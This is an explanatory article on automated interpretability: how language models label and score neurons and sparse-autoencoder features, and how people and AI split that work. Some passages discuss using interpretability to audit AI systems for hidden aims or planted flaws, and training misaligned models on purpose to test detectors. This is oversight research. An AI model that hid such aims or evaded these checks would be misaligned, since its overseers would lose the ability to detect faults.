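# Automated interpretability: how people and AI models divide the work of explaining neural networks

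## What automated interpretability is and how the work is divided

Automated interpretability is the use of AI models, mostly large language models, to find out how neural networks work internally. It is a branch of interpretability research, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from what happens inside it. Such research is needed because developers can build a working network without being able to say how it arrives at an answer. They write the training procedure and choose the data, but training then adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, and no one specifies what any of them should do.

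*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) treats explaining a neural network as reverse engineering and splits it into three steps: decomposing the network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions. For most of the field's history, people did all of this by hand. Language models now write many of the descriptions and run many of the tests. Researchers call the network they want to explain the "subject model" to distinguish it from the models that explain it.

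### The parts that need explaining

A neuron is a small unit that takes in numbers from other units and outputs one number. That number, at a given point in a text or image, is the neuron's activation. Language models read text in tokens (words or pieces of words), so a neuron has one activation for each token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the example of a neuron whose activation is large whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. They would conclude that the neuron stands for blue only if changing its activation (a causal intervention) also pushed the model's output towards or away from blue things.

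Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains this with three imaginary neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Someone who inspects neuron 1 alone will find that it responds to both cats and chairs, and will have no single word for what it detects. Three neurons form only three pairs, so the network gains nothing in this example, but 1,000 neurons form 499,500 pairs. The scheme works only if few concepts are active at once. A cat on a chair makes all three neurons fire, so "bread" appears to be present too.

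The superposition hypothesis is that real networks similarly store more concepts than they have neurons. Barez and colleagues caution that it remains a hypothesis, because polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give each concept its own.

If concepts lie in combinations of neurons, the combination is the better thing to study. Write the activity of the three neurons as a list, and "cat" is the direction (1, 1, 0). A feature is a direction of this kind, which researchers treat as one unit of meaning. To find features they usually train a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that rewrites the subject model's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the rewritten activity is

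$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **x** is the original list of activations, **b** a constant, *F* the number of features in the dictionary, **d**ᵢ the direction of feature *i*, and *f*ᵢ(**x**) the strength of that feature, which is never negative. Training minimises

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

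on average over many tokens. The left-hand term penalises inaccurate rewriting. The right-hand term penalises the use of many features at once, and the constant λ sets the balance between the two. On the toy network, a successful autoencoder would rewrite (1, 1, 0) as roughly one unit of "cat", with no "chair" and no "bread". On Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the rewritten activity accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the original.

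The autoencoder doesn't give its features labels, which are short descriptions such as "the Golden Gate Bridge feature." Feature 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary got that label only after somebody looked at the passages that activated it. Templeton and colleagues report that the strongest activations are nearly all references to the bridge, while weaker ones include similar bridges and other monuments. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the text is irrelevant to the bridge most of the time the feature is active. A label that fits a feature's strongest activations can therefore be misleading about the rest.

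A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a particular task. For example, given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) takes its circuit for this task from earlier work on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The circuit has 18 attention heads, which are components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Human researchers had sorted the heads into six groups by function. Explaining the circuit means saying what each group contributes to the answer "Mary".

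### Why people cannot label everything

The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has about 34 million features. Labelling them at one minute each would take about 570,000 hours, or some 280 working years of 2,000 hours each.

About 65% of the features in this dictionary were "dead", meaning they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, so there is nothing to label. Labeling the remaining 12 million or so would still take about 200,000 hours, or roughly a century of one person's work.

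A minute per feature is also a low estimate. Templeton and colleagues illustrate each feature with examples from the 20 passages that activate it most strongly, and a person reading all 20 in a minute has three seconds for each. That leaves no time to look at weaker activations or test an explanation of the feature. And the dictionary covers only one layer of one model.

A hundred full-time labellers could label the live features in about a year, so the work is possible but slow and expensive. By then the developer may well have replaced the model, and a new dictionary needs new labels. Even for a single model, labels may not carry over from one team to another. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams mapping the same AI have reported different results.

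GPT-2 is an older and smaller model, and the version that OpenAI studied in 2023 has 307,200 neurons. Spending a minute on each would take 5,120 hours, or about two and a half working years. A small team could have done that by hand, but it could not have kept up as researchers moved to larger models and to dictionaries of features.

There are fewer circuits to explain, but each takes much longer. Researchers have to find a pattern in many experimental results, form a hypothesis and write prompts to test it, usually several times. Haklay and colleagues describe human expertise as the bottleneck in this work, which has typically needed several researchers.

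### Who decides what

Language models can take over varying amounts of the work from people. Haklay and colleagues describe increasing levels of autonomy, from fixed one-shot workflows to agents that plan their own research. An interpretability agent is a language model that chooses and runs experiments on a subject model over several rounds and revises its explanation as it goes. The table shows the typical form of four arrangements, though individual projects mix them.

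| Level of autonomy | Who chooses the units to explain | Who chooses the experiments | Who sets the success measure | Who judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot labelling | People: for example, every neuron in a model or every feature in a dictionary | People, through a fixed recipe for the evidence that the labelling model sees | People: usually how well the label predicts activations | A scoring model; people may check some examples |
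| Iterative refinement by an agent | People: for example, the components of a known circuit | The agent, using tools that people supply | People: for example, agreement with published explanations | A judge model; people examine the disagreements |
| Open-ended investigation by an agent | The agent, within a subject model that people supply | The agent, within the access that people allow | People: for example, whether the agent finds a flaw they planted | People or a judge model, against the known answer if there is one |
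| Models trained to turn activations into text | People, who pick the layer and the position in the text | Nobody for each reading; people design the training instead | People: usually how well a second network can rebuild the activation from the text | The second network during training; people and other models afterwards |

One-shot labelling gives the language model the fewest decisions to make. People select the evidence, and an explainer model uses it to write a label. A scorer model then uses the label to predict activations, so that the label can be graded. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 did both jobs for the neurons of GPT-2.

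An agent that refines its explanation chooses which experiments to run, but people usually choose what it studies. Haklay and colleagues' agent designs its own tests after a researcher specifies the task and the circuit. Developers sometimes build this limit into the software. The system prompt in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) lets the user set the concepts, the subject model and the layer, and forbids the coordinating agent from inventing new tasks.

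In an open-ended investigation, people give the agent a whole model and a broad question, such as whether the model has a hidden aim. The agent has to decide where to look, which makes its failures harder to interpret. If it reports nothing, the model may be harmless, or the agent may have looked in the wrong place.

Models trained to turn activations into text need no separate labelling stage. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts them with sparse autoencoders, whose features are labelled afterwards by inspection. A natural language autoencoder replaces the sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features with an English description. One network writes the description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from it. People still choose which activations to use as input. For instance, the baseline system in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language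 Autoencoders* (2026) takes activations from layer 24 of the language model Qwen3-8B, one token at a time. A good reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the activation, but not that every statement in the description is true.

People set the success measure in all four arrangements, and if the measure is poor, poor explanations will score well however capable the model is. More autonomy doesn't guarantee better results either. Haklay and colleagues compared their agent with a one-shot system that received a fixed set of experimental outputs, and the two performed about equally well.

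Barez and colleagues propose dividing the work by stage. Automated methods would extract candidate features and circuits, rank them, draft explanations, run consistency and causal checks, and compile reports. People would define the scope, adjust priorities, audit some of the explanations, investigate failures, and draw conclusions. The proposal assumes that people have the time and skill to do their share.

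### Why OpenAI wanted to automate the work

When OpenAI announced the neuron-labelling project in 2023, it gave the practical reason that manual inspection does not scale to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. It also stated the more ambitious goal of automating alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

The argument comes from OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which has three pillars: training AI systems with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate AI output, and training them to do alignment research. OpenAI reasoned that nobody knew of an alignment method that would keep working however capable AI systems became, and that finding one would probably be very difficult. It therefore aimed to build a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people can. Human researchers would spend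 more time reviewing the system's work and less time producing their own. The plan depends on OpenAI's belief that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it, especially with AI assistance.

Neuron labelling was a convenient place to begin because the evidence is text with numbers attached, the answer is a sentence, and a scorer can grade that sentence without a person reading it. The method should also improve as language models do, and OpenAI found that average scores rose with the capability of the explainer. At the time, most explanations scored poorly and GPT-4's were worse than those of human labellers, so the case for the project rested more on expected improvement than on the labels themselves.

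Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) proposed a second use for automated interpretability. The new goal was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, and one way to validate it would be to search its internals automatically for problems. Automated interpretability was now a way to check this AI researcher as well as an example of the work it would take over.

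Using AI to inspect AI risks circularity, because if both models have the same weaknesses, both may miss the same fault. OpenAI's 2022 plan acknowledged that AI assistance could amplify subtle biases in the assistant, and that even the least capable models able to help might be too dangerous without proper alignment. As a safeguard, OpenAI proposed in its 2023 Superalignment announcement to train misaligned models on purpose and see whether its techniques detected them. *Automated Interpretability*, a university class page by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), describes the team behind the neuron project as departed, but other groups have continued the work.

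Whether OpenAI's argument holds for interpretability depends on how reliably automated labels, scores and agents' reports describe what the subject model does. It also depends on whether human checking limits the pace of the work, secures its quality, or does neither. Haklay and colleagues regard manual evaluation as a serious obstacle to scale. Barez and colleagues insist that automated interpretability still needs human oversight to catch systematic errors, though they also list the risk that oversight becomes a bottleneck.

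How much of a bottleneck human review creates depends on the purpose of the check. Barez and colleagues suggest that experts review a random share of the explanations, for example 5%. For 34 million features, that would be 1.7 million labels, which would take one person about 14 working years at a minute each. Reviewing a random sample of 1,000 labels would take 17 hours and would estimate the share of bad ones to within about three percentage points, but it would not show which of the millions of unread labels are bad. Both calculations also assume the reviewer is right, and Haklay and colleagues found that published explanations by human experts can themselves be subjective or incomplete.

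## Writing a label for a neuron or feature

In one-shot labelling, the explainer cannot ask for more evidence, so the label depends on which passages people chose and how they marked them.

### The procedure

The usual procedure comes from OpenAI's 2023 project, in which GPT-4 labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL. The first step is to run a large amount of text through the model being explained and record each neuron's activation on every token. OpenAI used 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2's training data, according to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023).

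For each neuron, OpenAI gave the explainer the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token. The class notes by Atkinson and Feucht give different numbers (50,000 excerpts and the top 20), but in both accounts the explainer received only excerpts that strongly activated the neuron. OpenAI had found that these worked better than random excerpts.

The explainer's prompt also has to show which words in a passage activated the neuron. OpenAI listed every token with its activation beside it, which took about four times as many tokens as the plain text. Lee and colleagues tried shorter formats, including one that gave the plain passage followed by a list of the tokens with the highest activations. This format cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. Labels written by GPT-3.5 scored higher with it than with OpenAI's format, but with GPT-4 the format made no significant difference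 to the average score.

The prompt format could still change individual labels. The project page for *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* shows the labels GPT-4 wrote for neuron 674 in layer 42 under five formats. Members of the team rated one label, "phrases implying successful achievement or performance", 4.6 out of 5, and another, "verbs followed by adverbs or prepositions", 3.6.

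The marked passages then go into a prompt with instructions. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ask their explainer to summarise what the marked words have in common, keep the answer short, and not list several possible interpretations. They also include worked examples, such as one where the marked words are idioms like "over the moon" and the sample answer is a label about common idioms in positive text. These instructions suit a feature with one meaning better than a polysemantic neuron, which might need a list to be described accurately.

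Finally, the label goes into a database with a record of its origin. Neuronpedia is a public database of features, and its *oai_token-act-pair* page shows labels from OpenAI's recipe next to the name of the explainer and some of the text. For example, GPT-4o wrote the label "the beginning of a new text or document" for feature 8720 in a dictionary for Google's Gemma 2B.

### What OpenAI's labels were worth

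GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons across 48 layers and scored each label, with 1 being perfect. OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8, or about one in 300. Most of these neurons were not very interesting, and GPT-4 failed to explain many neurons that OpenAI's researchers did find interesting. Lee and colleagues note that the 1,000 top-scoring neurons were mostly in the early layers.

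Most labels may have scored poorly because GPT-4 was a weak labeller, since the contractors Bills and colleagues hired wrote better ones. Another possible reason is that many neurons have no short description, because they are polysemantic or respond to something people have no word for.

OpenAI tested the second possibility by searching for directions that were easier to explain than single neurons. With the same explainer, the directions it found in layer 10 scored 0.718 on average and the neurons 0.147, according to Atkinson and Feucht. Some of the gain was built in, because the search adjusted each direction to raise its score.

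### EleutherAI's pipeline

Paulo and colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI, built an open-source pipeline for explaining the features of sparse autoencoders. Their subject models were Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and they collected activations on ten million tokens of web text. Their explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, received 40 passages per feature, each 32 tokens long.

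The sample of text determines which features can get a label. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% never activated on the web text. When Paulo and colleagues switched to text closer to the autoencoder's training data, the figure fell to 1%.

They then varied the other choices on a test set of more than 500 features. The table shows median scores, which measure how often a scorer, given the label, could tell whether the markers in a passage were on the right words. Random labels scored 0.51, about the same as guessing.

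| Choice | Median score |
|---|---|
| Which passages | Strongest only: 0.73; random choice from all activating passages: 0.76; a fixed number from each activation level: 0.77 |
| How many passages | 10: 0.73; 20: 0.74; 40: 0.76; 60: 0.75 |
| Activation values in the prompt | With: 0.76; without: 0.75 |
| Explainer | Llama 3.1 8B: 0.70; Llama 3.1 70B: 0.76; Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 0.75; people: 0.75 |

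Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between features. In the standard set-up, the middle half of the features scored between 0.67 and 0.86. Asking the explainer to reason step by step made labelling much slower without a significant gain. Passage length also made little difference, though Paulo and colleagues expect 32 tokens to be too few for features that depend on longer text.

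Replacing the 8B explainer with Llama 70B improved the scores, but neither Claude 3.5 Sonnet nor people, who labelled 100 of the features, did better than Llama 70B. On this measure, the scores now seem to be limited by the evidence the explainer receives and by the features themselves, rather than by the explainer. Human labels still scored higher than Claude's (0.36 versus 0.30) on the kind of test OpenAI had used, which requires predicting the activation at each token.

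Paulo and colleagues estimate that labelling a million features costs $200. That looks low, since the passages alone would cost over $400 at the per-token price they use for scoring. But even $1,000 would be far less than the cost of human labelling. Scoring a million labels with the same model would cost more, around $6,000 with one of their cheaper methods. Cost therefore isn't much of an obstacle to labelling every feature in a large dictionary.

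### Strongest activations or a spread

If the explainer receives only the strongest examples, its label may be too narrow. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature from layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B. The passages with the highest activations were about buffers, in settings from physical barriers to chemistry and data processing. The explainer labelled the feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another.

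Passages from the whole range of activations also included "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" (the television series), which didn't fit a label about separating or protecting. Given these passages, the explainer wrote a broader label that covered buffers, zones and cushions as well as the "buff" words. A scorer could tell activating passages from others with 74% accuracy using the narrow label and 93% using the broader one.

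The broader label is still clumsy. A label about spelling might be shorter and just as accurate, because "buffer", "buff" and "Buffy" share their first four letters but very little meaning. The strongest examples alone gave no reason to consider spelling, because a label based on meaning fitted all of them.

Using a wider range of examples can also make a label worse. Another feature activated most strongly on descriptions of food, often leftovers, and a label based on those passages was 89% accurate. When the explainer was given a random sample of activating passages instead, it missed the food and wrote a vague label about prepositions, articles and words of possession. That label was 54% accurate, barely better than guessing.

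Labels from a spread of activation strengths do slightly better on average, as the table shows. Labels from only the strongest examples are better for ruling out passages that don't activate the feature, but worse for identifying those that activate it weakly. Finding every passage in which a feature is active therefore requires the broader label, though the narrower one may be enough for someone who only wants to know what an unusually high activation means.

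### Adding passages that do not activate the unit

Activating passages can't show the explainer when a label is too broad. Suppose a neuron responds to "stop" only after "don't". Every example contains "stop", so the explainer may settle on "the word stop". If it also receives "the bus stop" with no activation, that label is clearly wrong. In an early example of this problem, Bills and colleagues describe finding a "don't stop" neuron and noticing that labels were too broad. EleutherAI adds that OpenAI's scoring method may miss the error, because a scorer that marks "stop" as active in every context can still achieve a high correlation.

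Random passages make poor contrasts because most features are active in less than 0.1% of the text, so a random passage will rarely contain the relevant word. Paulo and colleagues raise this as a problem for scoring and suggest using features with similar directions to find counterexamples. The same reasoning applies to labelling, but such counterexamples take extra work to find and leave less room in the prompt for activating passages. In EleutherAI's standard set-up, the explainer gets only activating passages, so its only contrast is the unmarked words around the active ones.

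### What triggers a unit or what it does

A label based on passages that activate a unit describes only what makes it activate, not how the model uses that activation, however well people choose the passages. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might cause the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences, and the same passages would activate it in either case.

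Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, therefore label features by their effect on the output. A language model ends each step by converting its internal activity into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score makes that token more likely to come next. Their first method, VocabProj, applies this conversion to the feature's direction **d** alone:

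$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{d})$$

LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, *W*<sub>U</sub> is the matrix that turns internal activity into token scores, and **w** is the resulting list of scores. The explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest, and writes a label from those. The method uses no text and takes only one matrix multiplication. However, it ignores how later layers change the feature, and works less well for features in early layers.

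TokenChange is a causal intervention. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 32 short random prompts through the model, forced the feature to a high value and measured how much each token's score changed on average. The explainer then wrote a label from the tokens that changed most.

To compare the methods, they tested each label in two ways. On the input side, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. On the output side, they amplified the feature while the subject model generated text. A judge model then had to pick which of three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

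Labels based on strongly activating passages usually did better on the input test. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 86% of these labels passed, compared with 71% of VocabProj's and 74% of TokenChange's. The order reversed on the output test. For one group of features in Gemma 2 2B, the judge matched 49% of the passage-based labels, 57% of VocabProj's and 55% of TokenChange's. Combining all the evidence generally gave the best results on both tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the output test is noisy. The input test is lenient, since a label passes even if the difference in activation is tiny.

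The text that activates a feature and the feature's effect on the model's output can complement each other. One feature activates mainly on sentences about business and competition, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, these observations suggest expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which a label based on either observation alone would not convey.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features. The labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they described different aspects that combined into a fuller account, and for another 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. The sample included only features whose labels had passed both tests, so it leaves out the hardest cases.

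Output-based methods can also label features that no passage in the sample activates. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts for 1,850 apparently dead features, using the tokens that VocabProj and TokenChange had picked out. The prompts activated 62% of the features in one type of dictionary and 9% in another. Most of the successful prompts consisted of a start-of-text marker and a single token, so it is unclear how often these features matter in ordinary text.

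Paulo and colleagues give another argument for output-based labels. As subject models become more capable, the conditions that activate a feature may become too complicated to summarise, while its effect stays simple. For example, they found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the passages that activate it have no simple description.

The better choice depends on what people want to do with the label. They need to know a feature's effect if they want to steer a model by amplifying it, and what activates the feature if they want to use it as a warning sign. VocabProj and TokenChange rely on the effect being expressible in tokens, so they may work poorly for a feature that tracks, say, a word's position in the text.

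### Training a model to write labels

All of these methods gather fresh evidence about each feature and give it to a general-purpose explainer. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, instead trained a model to go straight from a feature's direction to a label. They add the direction to the model's own internal activity while it reads a fixed prompt asking which concept has been injected:

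$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{\mathbf{d}}{\|\mathbf{d}\|}$$

Here **h** is the activity at one of the last four tokens of the prompt, **d** is the feature's direction, and *n̄* is the average size of the activity at those tokens. α is usually 0.2, which makes the injected direction a fifth of that average. Training adjusts only the layers after the injection, so that the direction keeps its original meaning when it enters the model. The model learns to complete the prompt with the feature's existing label.

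Those labels came from Neuronpedia, and they were often bad. Before training, Meng and colleagues manually checked 200 random features in a dictionary for Google's Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the most strongly activating passages had no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, only 23 (11.5% of the sample) had an accurate label.

Meng and colleagues used another language model, Qwen3-30B, to filter the labels. It examined up to 12 passages for each feature and rated, from 1 to 5, how consistent the active words were and how specific the label was. It also judged whether the label fitted each passage. Features that passed went through a stricter round with up to eight passages, in which both ratings had to reach 4 and the label had to fit at least 87.5% of the passages. The researchers then read 50 of the surviving pairs and found them generally sound. In all, people inspected 250 features, enough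 to discover that most labels were unusable and to spot-check the filter, while the model made the tens of thousands of individual decisions.

The largest version, built on Gemma 3 27B, was trained on 48,000 pairs. Its labels for features outside the training data agreed with Neuronpedia's in 52% of cases, according to a judge model, up from under 2% before training. Agreement was 81% for a stricter selection of features from the low-numbered part of the dictionary, where good labels are more common. The judge leniently accepted labels that were broader or narrower than Neuronpedia's, or closely associated with them.

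The main gain is that labeling a new dictionary no longer requires another search through millions of tokens. The same trained model reached 64% agreement on a smaller dictionary for the same layer without further training. To label features from other models, Meng and colleagues trained an adapter that translates directions from one model's internal activity to another's. For the 4B version of Gemma 3, this gave 33% agreement, compared with 38% when that model was trained to label its own features.

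Some of SAEVerbalizer's labels look more precise than Neuronpedia's. Neuronpedia labels one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer labels it "forever", the word that consistently activates it most strongly. But Meng and colleagues selected such cases by hand, and agreement with Neuronpedia can't show which label is right when the two differ.

The test features had also passed the filter, so the results apply to the minority of features with a clear pattern and a usable label. SAEVerbalizer produces a fluent phrase for any direction, including ones where a person could find no pattern. The method was meant to make reading the text unnecessary, but it gives no supporting passages, so anyone who wants to check a phrase still has to read the text.

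## Scoring a label

An explainer can write a fluent label even for a unit with no pattern, so researchers need a way to tell good labels from bad ones without reading the passages behind each one. The usual test is whether someone who has never seen the unit can use the label to predict when it activates. A scorer reads the label and some passages and predicts the unit's activations, and a program compares these predictions with the recorded activations.

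One reason Paulo and colleagues want scores is to flag features that no short label fits. Scores can also help researchers choose prompts and explainers, and a low average across a dictionary may mean that the autoencoder is poor. A single low score doesn't show whether the problem is the label, the unit, or a scorer that misapplied a good label.

### Simulation

OpenAI's 2023 project used simulation, in which the scorer predicts the unit's activation on every token of a passage. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations *a* and the simulated ones *s*:

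$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2\,\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

The index *t* runs over the tokens, and the bars mark averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the activations, and 0 means there is no linear relation between them.

Suppose a passage has six tokens with true activations (0, 0, 8, 0, 6, 0), and the scorer predicts (0, 2, 8, 0, 2, 0). The averages are 2.33 and 2. The numerator is 48 and the sums of squared deviations from those averages are 67.3 and 48, so the correlation is 48/√(67.3 × 48), or about 0.84.

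That is a high score for a prediction with two clear mistakes. The scorer predicted some activity on the second token, where there was none, and only a third of the activation on the fifth. If it had predicted (0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0), missing the fifth token entirely, it would still have scored 0.76, because one strong activation can account for most of the correlation. Halving every prediction would leave the score unchanged, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

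A label scores well under simulation if it identifies the right tokens and roughly how strongly each one activates the unit. Simulation also takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually run it on a small mix of random passages and those that activate the unit most strongly. This mix contains few weak activations and few near misses, such as "stop" without "don't" for the "don't stop" neuron. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) adds that simulation tends to favour broad labels.

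"Simulation" doesn't always refer to the same test. For example, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) define simulation token by token in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, but their published prompt instructs the scorer to give one number per text.

### Detection and fuzzing

A sparse autoencoder's feature is inactive on nearly all text, so knowing when it is active matters more than knowing how strongly. Paulo and colleagues therefore treat a label as a yes-or-no classifier. In detection, the scorer reads the label and a batch of five passages, then picks out the passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, some words in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether they fit the label. In some passages the marked words are the ones that activated the feature, and in the rest they are other words.

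One way to score the answers is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two kinds of passage:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{active passages caught}}{\text{active passages}} + \frac{\text{inactive passages rejected}}{\text{inactive passages}}\right)$$

If the scorer identifies 80% of the activating passages and wrongly flags 10% of the others, the score is (0.80 + 0.90)/2 = 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

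Many studies instead report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the scorer rates a randomly chosen active passage higher than a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counting half. The AUROC equals balanced accuracy if the scorer only answers yes or no, but it also takes the scorer's confidence into account when that is available.

A label can score well on detection by describing the right kind of passage, even if it points to the wrong word. Fuzzing tests whether the label points to the right word, so a label can score well even if it is too vague to pick out the right passages. One feature in Gemma 2 9B had a label about verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because a marked "is" clearly fits the label. It scored 0.43 on detection, slightly worse than guessing, because ordinary sentences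 are full of such verbs and the label doesn't specify which ones activate the feature.

Fuzzing is also easier than simulation because the markers show the scorer where to look. Another feature's label, which described web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing because the scorer could easily tell a marked address from other marked text. It scored only 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to predict which parts of the address would activate the feature.

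### Surprisal and embeddings

Surprisal scoring doesn't require the scorer to answer a question. A base language model, one trained only to continue text, reads a passage after the label **z** and again after a stock description, "Various unrelated sentences", written here as **z̃**. The value of the label for passage **x** is the increase in the passage's log-probability:

$$v(\mathbf{x}) = \log p(\mathbf{x}\mid\mathbf{z}) - \log p(\mathbf{x}\mid\tilde{\mathbf{z}})$$

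A good label should make activating passages less surprising, and should do so more than it does for other passages. The score is the AUROC of *v* for separating the two groups. This rewards labels that describe both the topic and the wording, but it depends on how well the base model adjusts its predictions to a description. Paulo and colleagues found that surprisal agreed least with their other measures, and they think their set-up could be improved.

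Embedding scoring takes even less compute. A small model converts the label and each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score measures whether passages that activate the feature lie closer to the label than other passages do. This method works badly for labels about grammar. For example, a feature that activates on "plus" had a label about logical operators and conjunctions, which scored 0.73 on simulation and 0.43 on embedding. A sentence about installation costs may contain "plus", but its meaning is very different from that of a label about conjunctions.

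### Rare features and balanced tests

A scorer with a balanced accuracy of 0.85 can still be wrong about most of the passages it marks as active when the feature is rare. On a test of 100 active and 100 inactive passages, the scorer marks 90 as active, and 80 of those are correct. But suppose that in ordinary text the feature is active in only 1 of every 1,000 passages. Out of 100,000 passages, the scorer correctly marks 80 of the 100 active ones, but it also wrongly marks 10% of the 99,900 inactive ones, which is 9,990 passages. Under 1% of the passages it marks as active are correct.

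In general, if *π* is the share of passages that activate the feature, *h* the share of those that the scorer catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of correct positive answers (the precision) is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{h\pi}{h\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

In this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08% for half the positive answers to be right. A test with 100 inactive passages cannot measure a rate that low. Even if the scorer made no false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, in which case fewer than 3% of its positive answers on ordinary text would be right. Some tests are much smaller. Van der Ben and colleagues tested detection on ten activating and ten random passages per feature, so a single false alarm changes the measured rate by ten percentage points. They also found that scores for the same feature varied widely with the choice of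 examples.

Balanced tests are still a sensible way to compare labels. If a feature is active in about one of every 1,000 passages, a scorer that always answered "inactive" would be 99.9% accurate on a natural sample. But anyone who uses a label to search ordinary text for a feature's activations also needs to know how rare the feature is, because a balanced score doesn't give the probability that a positive prediction is right.

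### Purity

Someone who uses a feature as a warning sign has the reverse question, which is whether the labelled concept is present when the feature activates. Puri and colleagues measure this with purity. The scorer never predicts an activation. It rates how clearly each passage expresses the label: 0 for not at all, 1 for partly and 2 for clearly. After discarding the passages rated 1, a program ranks the rest by the feature's activation and computes the average precision:

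$$AP = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

At each activation threshold *j*, the precision *p*ⱼ is the share of passages above the threshold that fit the label, and the recall *r*ⱼ is the share of all fitting passages that lie above it. Suppose there are four passages, ranked from highest to lowest activation, and only the first and third fit. The precision is 1 at the first passage and 2/3 at the third, so purity is (1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83. If the top two passages swapped places, purity would fall to about 0.58.

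Purity penalises labels that leave out some of what strongly activates the feature, so it can expose a polysemantic unit whose label covers only one meaning, which simulation can miss. Puri and colleagues examined published labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, written by an explainer that other researchers had trained on labels with high simulation scores. The top 10% of these labels by simulation score were only marginally better than average on two of the study's other measures, and worse than average on purity.

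Purity values from samples with different shares of fitting passages are not directly comparable, because a random ranking gives an average precision roughly equal to that share. Discarding the partial matches also removes the cases that would test the boundary of a label. One set of ratings by GPT-4o had 24,766 partial matches and only 19,716 clear ones. Partial matches are dropped because scorers disagree about them most. GPT-4o mini gave the same rating as GPT-4o for 93% of the passages that GPT-4o had rated 0, 79% of those rated 2, and only 45% of those rated 1, the partial matches. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) follows the same procedure.

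A label can have high purity and still be too broad. One feature activates on the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt", which scored well on purity. Puri and colleagues catch such cases by also measuring clarity, for which a language model writes new passages based on the label. Passages about ordinary belts did not activate the feature strongly, so the label scored low on clarity.

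### Scoring by causal intervention

All of these measures test how well a label describes when a unit activates. To test how well it describes what the unit does, researchers intervene on the unit and examine the text that the subject model then writes.

Paulo and colleagues measure how much easier the label is to guess from the altered text than from normal text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{i}}\log p(\mathbf{z}\mid\mathbf{i}) - \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{g}}\log p(\mathbf{z}\mid\mathbf{g})\Big]$$

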